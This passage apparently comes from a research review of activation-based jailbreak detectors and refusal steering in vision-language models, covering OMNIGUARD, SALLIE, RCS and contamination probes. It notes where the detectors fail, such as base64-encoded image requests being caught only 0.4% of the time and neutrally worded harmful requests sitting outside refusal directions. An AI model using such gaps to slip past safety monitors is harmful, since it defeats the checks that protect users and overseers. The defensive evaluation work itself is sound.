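The first mean covers explicitly harmful text that the model refuses, and the second covers risky image-text requests that it fails to refuse. Adding many of these directions $v$ to the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B made the models much more likely to refuse risky image-text requests. This supports the claim of a shared direction, though less cleanly than *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions* does, because calculating $v$ requires examples with images.

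The directions generally made refusal of harmless questions more likely too. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared the two increases and chose layers where the effect on risky requests was much larger, such as layer 16 in Qwen and layer 15 in Gemma. They measured each increase in log-odds:

$$R = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reply begins with a refusal word. This scale can hide large differences in behaviour. Raising $p$ from 5% to 50% increases $R$ by 2.9, while raising it from 0.1% to 2% increases $R$ by 3.0. The increases are almost equal, but the first affects nearly half of all requests and the second affects about one in fifty.

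Their tests of full replies are therefore more informative. On SIUO, a benchmark in which the text and image are each harmless alone, the chosen direction cut Gemma's rate of unsafe replies from 68.9% to 11.4%. It also lowered Gemma's score on MM-Vet, the visual question benchmark, from 62.8 to 56.0. After the researchers trained the direction to disturb harmless inputs less, the unsafe rate was 23.4% and the MM-Vet score was 62.3. That training used all the MM-Vet questions, so the recovered score is not independent evidence, but scores on two other general benchmarks stayed close to the original model's.

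### Why steering isn't detecting

These experiments steer a model, which means that they add a vector to its activations and observe how its replies change. A detector adds nothing. It measures where an activation already lies along a direction. Steering by $\alpha v$ moves every input by the same amount along that direction:

$$\frac{(h+\alpha v)^\top v}{\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{h^\top v}{\lVert v\rVert} + \alpha\lVert v\rVert$$

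Suppose harmful and harmless images both have an average position of 2 along $v$, with the same spread, and the model refuses when the position exceeds 5. Adding 4 to each position makes the model refuse most images of both kinds, so the direction influences refusals. But it can't distinguish harmful images from harmless ones better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). A probe can also reliably detect harmful inputs using a direction that has no influence on the reply.

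A probe that classifies poorly can still provide a useful direction for steering a model. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained on Qwen2-VL-2B's activations to distinguish left from right. It was only 60% accurate at distinguishing above from below, but amplifying the probe's direction corrected a third of the model's mistakes about above and below, far more than random directions did.

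Xiao and colleagues' measurements suggest that signs of refusal would be a poor detector for the requests they study. They compared pairs of requests with the same unsafe image and intent but different wording. Explicitly harmful wording put the activation much further along a refusal direction than neutral wording did. A threshold between the two groups would miss the neutrally worded requests, although steering can make a model refuse requests of this kind. To test detection directly, researchers could measure where risky and harmless image-text requests fall along a text-derived direction, without steering the model, and report the AUC.

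### The same recipe in different models

The experiments in *OMNIGUARD* support the claim that the same method works for training separate text and image classifiers, but not the paper's description of its classifier as independent of modality. Verma and colleagues fitted the text classifier to layer 57 of Llama-3.3-70B and the image classifier to layer 22 of Molmo-7B. The two models produce activation vectors of different lengths, so the text classifier couldn't take Molmo's activations as input.

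The image classifier is a small neural network trained on 3,024 harmful image-query pairs and 517 harmless ones. It caught between 89% and 100% of attacks on six benchmarks of image-query pairs, averaging 95.4%. It also caught nearly all encrypted requests in images that used rotation, mirroring or word replacement, but only 0.4% of those in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

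These image benchmarks contain only attacks, so a classifier that flagged every input would be 100% accurate. The main results don't include a false positive rate for images. All 517 harmless training examples came from MM-Vet v2, the dataset that Hua and colleagues found easy to separate from attacks. The text tests are more informative because some include harmless prompts. Accuracy averaged over 73 natural and cipher languages was 86.6% on AdvBench, which contains only harmful prompts, and 76.7% on Toxicity Jigsaw, which contains both kinds.

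*OMNIGUARD* tests whether an unchanged classifier works in new languages. A classifier trained on about half the languages had an average accuracy of 81.9% on the others, compared with 84.9% across all languages. But a classifier trained on ordinary English was close to 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on English requests hidden inside Python code. Its accuracy approached 100% after training on fewer than five examples of this new format.

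The same experiment would be easy to run across modalities. Researchers could fit a classifier to text prompts in Molmo-7B, apply it unchanged to image-query pairs in the same model, and then repeat the test in the other direction. A classifier fitted to image-query pairs might transfer better, because those pairs include some text, whereas text prompts include no images.

### A shared reference set

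SALLIE, the nearest-neighbour detector, comes closer to a common detector for text and images. For each model, Azov and colleagues pool both modalities in a single reference set, but they choose the layers, the number of neighbours and the threshold separately for each modality.

SALLIE pools text and image examples, but this doesn't show that examples of one modality help detect attacks in the other. If text and images occupy separate regions, all of an image's nearest neighbours will be images, and the text examples won't affect its score. SALLIE would then work as two separate detectors, one for text and one for images. Researchers could check this by counting how many of each image's neighbours are text. They could also remove every image from the reference set and measure how much worse the detector becomes at recognising image attacks.

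Azov and colleagues also tested whether SALLIE's settings carry over to a new model, Gemma-4-E2B. They kept the number of neighbours, the amount of PCA and the relative depth of the layers, all chosen on Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. They built a new reference set from Gemma-4's own activations. Resetting only the threshold then made a large difference:

| | Threshold before and after | F1 before and after | Attacks caught after | False positive rate after |
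|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 → 0.59 | 0.62 → 0.79 | 66.7% | 2.3% |
| Images | 0.90 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.98 | 96.4% | 0.7% |

This is good evidence that the recipe and most of its settings can work on another model, and that the threshold may not. It isn't evidence of transfer from text to images, because the reference set contained both. The recipe also didn't work on SmolVLM2, a model with 2.2 billion parameters, where F1 was below 0.6 for both text and images even after the researchers tuned every setting.

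The text and image scores come from different layers and different numbers of neighbours, so the same threshold means something different for each, and similar values don't show that one threshold could serve both. Gemma-4's new thresholds were 0.59 for text and 0.61 for images, and Phi-3.5's were 0.688 and 0.682. Gemma-3's were further apart, at 0.61 and 0.90.

SALLIE's scores also depend on the share of malicious examples in the reference set. By the published counts, that share is about 28% for text and 36% for inputs with images. If each input's neighbours all come from its own modality, this difference is another reason to expect different thresholds. Balancing the reference set and using the same layers for both modalities would test a common threshold more fairly.

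Such a test would also have to vary the words that accompany the images, because a text detector could appear to work on images just by responding to those words. Azov and colleagues ran EEG-Defender, a text-only detector, on the accompanying text alone. It caught about 94% of the image attacks and flagged 53% of the harmless image inputs. That false positive rate is too high for practical use, but the detector still did much better than chance without processing the images.

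### The choice of calibration rule

Azov and colleagues compared SALLIE with the nearest-neighbour version of Hua and colleagues' detector, RCS, under two rules for choosing its threshold. The strict rule catches as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives on validation data at or below 0.1%. SALLIE uses this rule too. RCS's own rule maximises a mixture of balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of attacks and harmless inputs classified correctly) and F1. The RCS results are averages over three training runs:

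| Model | SALLIE, F1 | RCS with the strict rule, F1 | RCS with its own rule, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On two of the three models, which detector has the higher F1 depends on the rule used. On Phi-3.5, RCS scores higher than the other detector with the strict rule but lower with RCS's own rule. On SmolVLM2, the opposite is true.

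F1 is misleading here because about 60% of the test inputs are attacks. Flagging every input would give an F1 of 0.75, which is higher than RCS's 0.71 on SmolVLM2. With its own decision rule, RCS flagged 89% to 94% of harmless images across the three models.

The results are more consistent for balanced accuracy, where SALLIE scored higher than RCS on all three models. With the strict rule, the scores on Phi-3.5 were close, at 0.875 for SALLIE and 0.871 for RCS. With RCS's own rule, the published averages imply that RCS's balanced accuracy was roughly 0.68 on Gemma-3, 0.70 on Phi-3.5 and 0.51 on SmolVLM2, all well below SALLIE's. However, RCS varied greatly between training runs. On Gemma-3 text, its F1 was 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32 in the three runs, so their average is a weak predictor of how a new run would perform.

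A threshold can also fail without a change of modality, as SALLIE's false alarms on new text showed. With the strict rule on Phi-3.5, RCS flagged an average of 32% of harmless text inputs, although its threshold had kept false positives at or below 0.1% on validation text. A high false positive rate on images therefore does not by itself show that the change of modality caused the problem. Researchers would need to compare it with the rate on text from an unfamiliar dataset.

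### A test for contamination probes

None of the contamination experiments described earlier fitted a probe to text questions and tested it on questions with images. *LUMIA* fitted separate probes to the vision encoder and the language model, and used examples from the same datasets to fit and test them. Liu and colleagues' probe for Wikipedia passages did little better than guessing even on other text, which is some reason to expect poor transfer between text and images.

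A direct test would need questions that exist in both forms. Researchers could adapt the random-assignment test proposed earlier by giving each unpublished photograph a description that contains everything needed to answer its questions. They would then:

1. Assign the questions at random to three groups. The model trains on the first group with descriptions and on the second with photographs, and it never trains on the third.
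2. Fit a text probe to some questions from the first and third groups, presenting them all with descriptions.
3. Test this probe on other questions from the second and third groups, presenting them all with photographs.
4. Fit an image probe and test it on text in the same way, and also test each probe on new questions in its own modality.

The AUCs might look like this:

| | Tested on text | Tested on images |
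|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted to text | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Probe fitted to images | 0.52 | 0.61 |

These invented results would mean that the method works on both modalities but the classifiers don't transfer. If the text probe had an AUC of 0.59 on images, the same classifier would work on both. To test whether the threshold transfers too, the researchers could set it to flag 5% of unseen text questions and measure what share of unseen image questions it flags.

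Researchers could also present the first group's questions with photographs, even though the model trained only on the descriptions. This would show whether a probe can detect a leak from text-only training when an investigator runs the benchmark in its normal form, with images.
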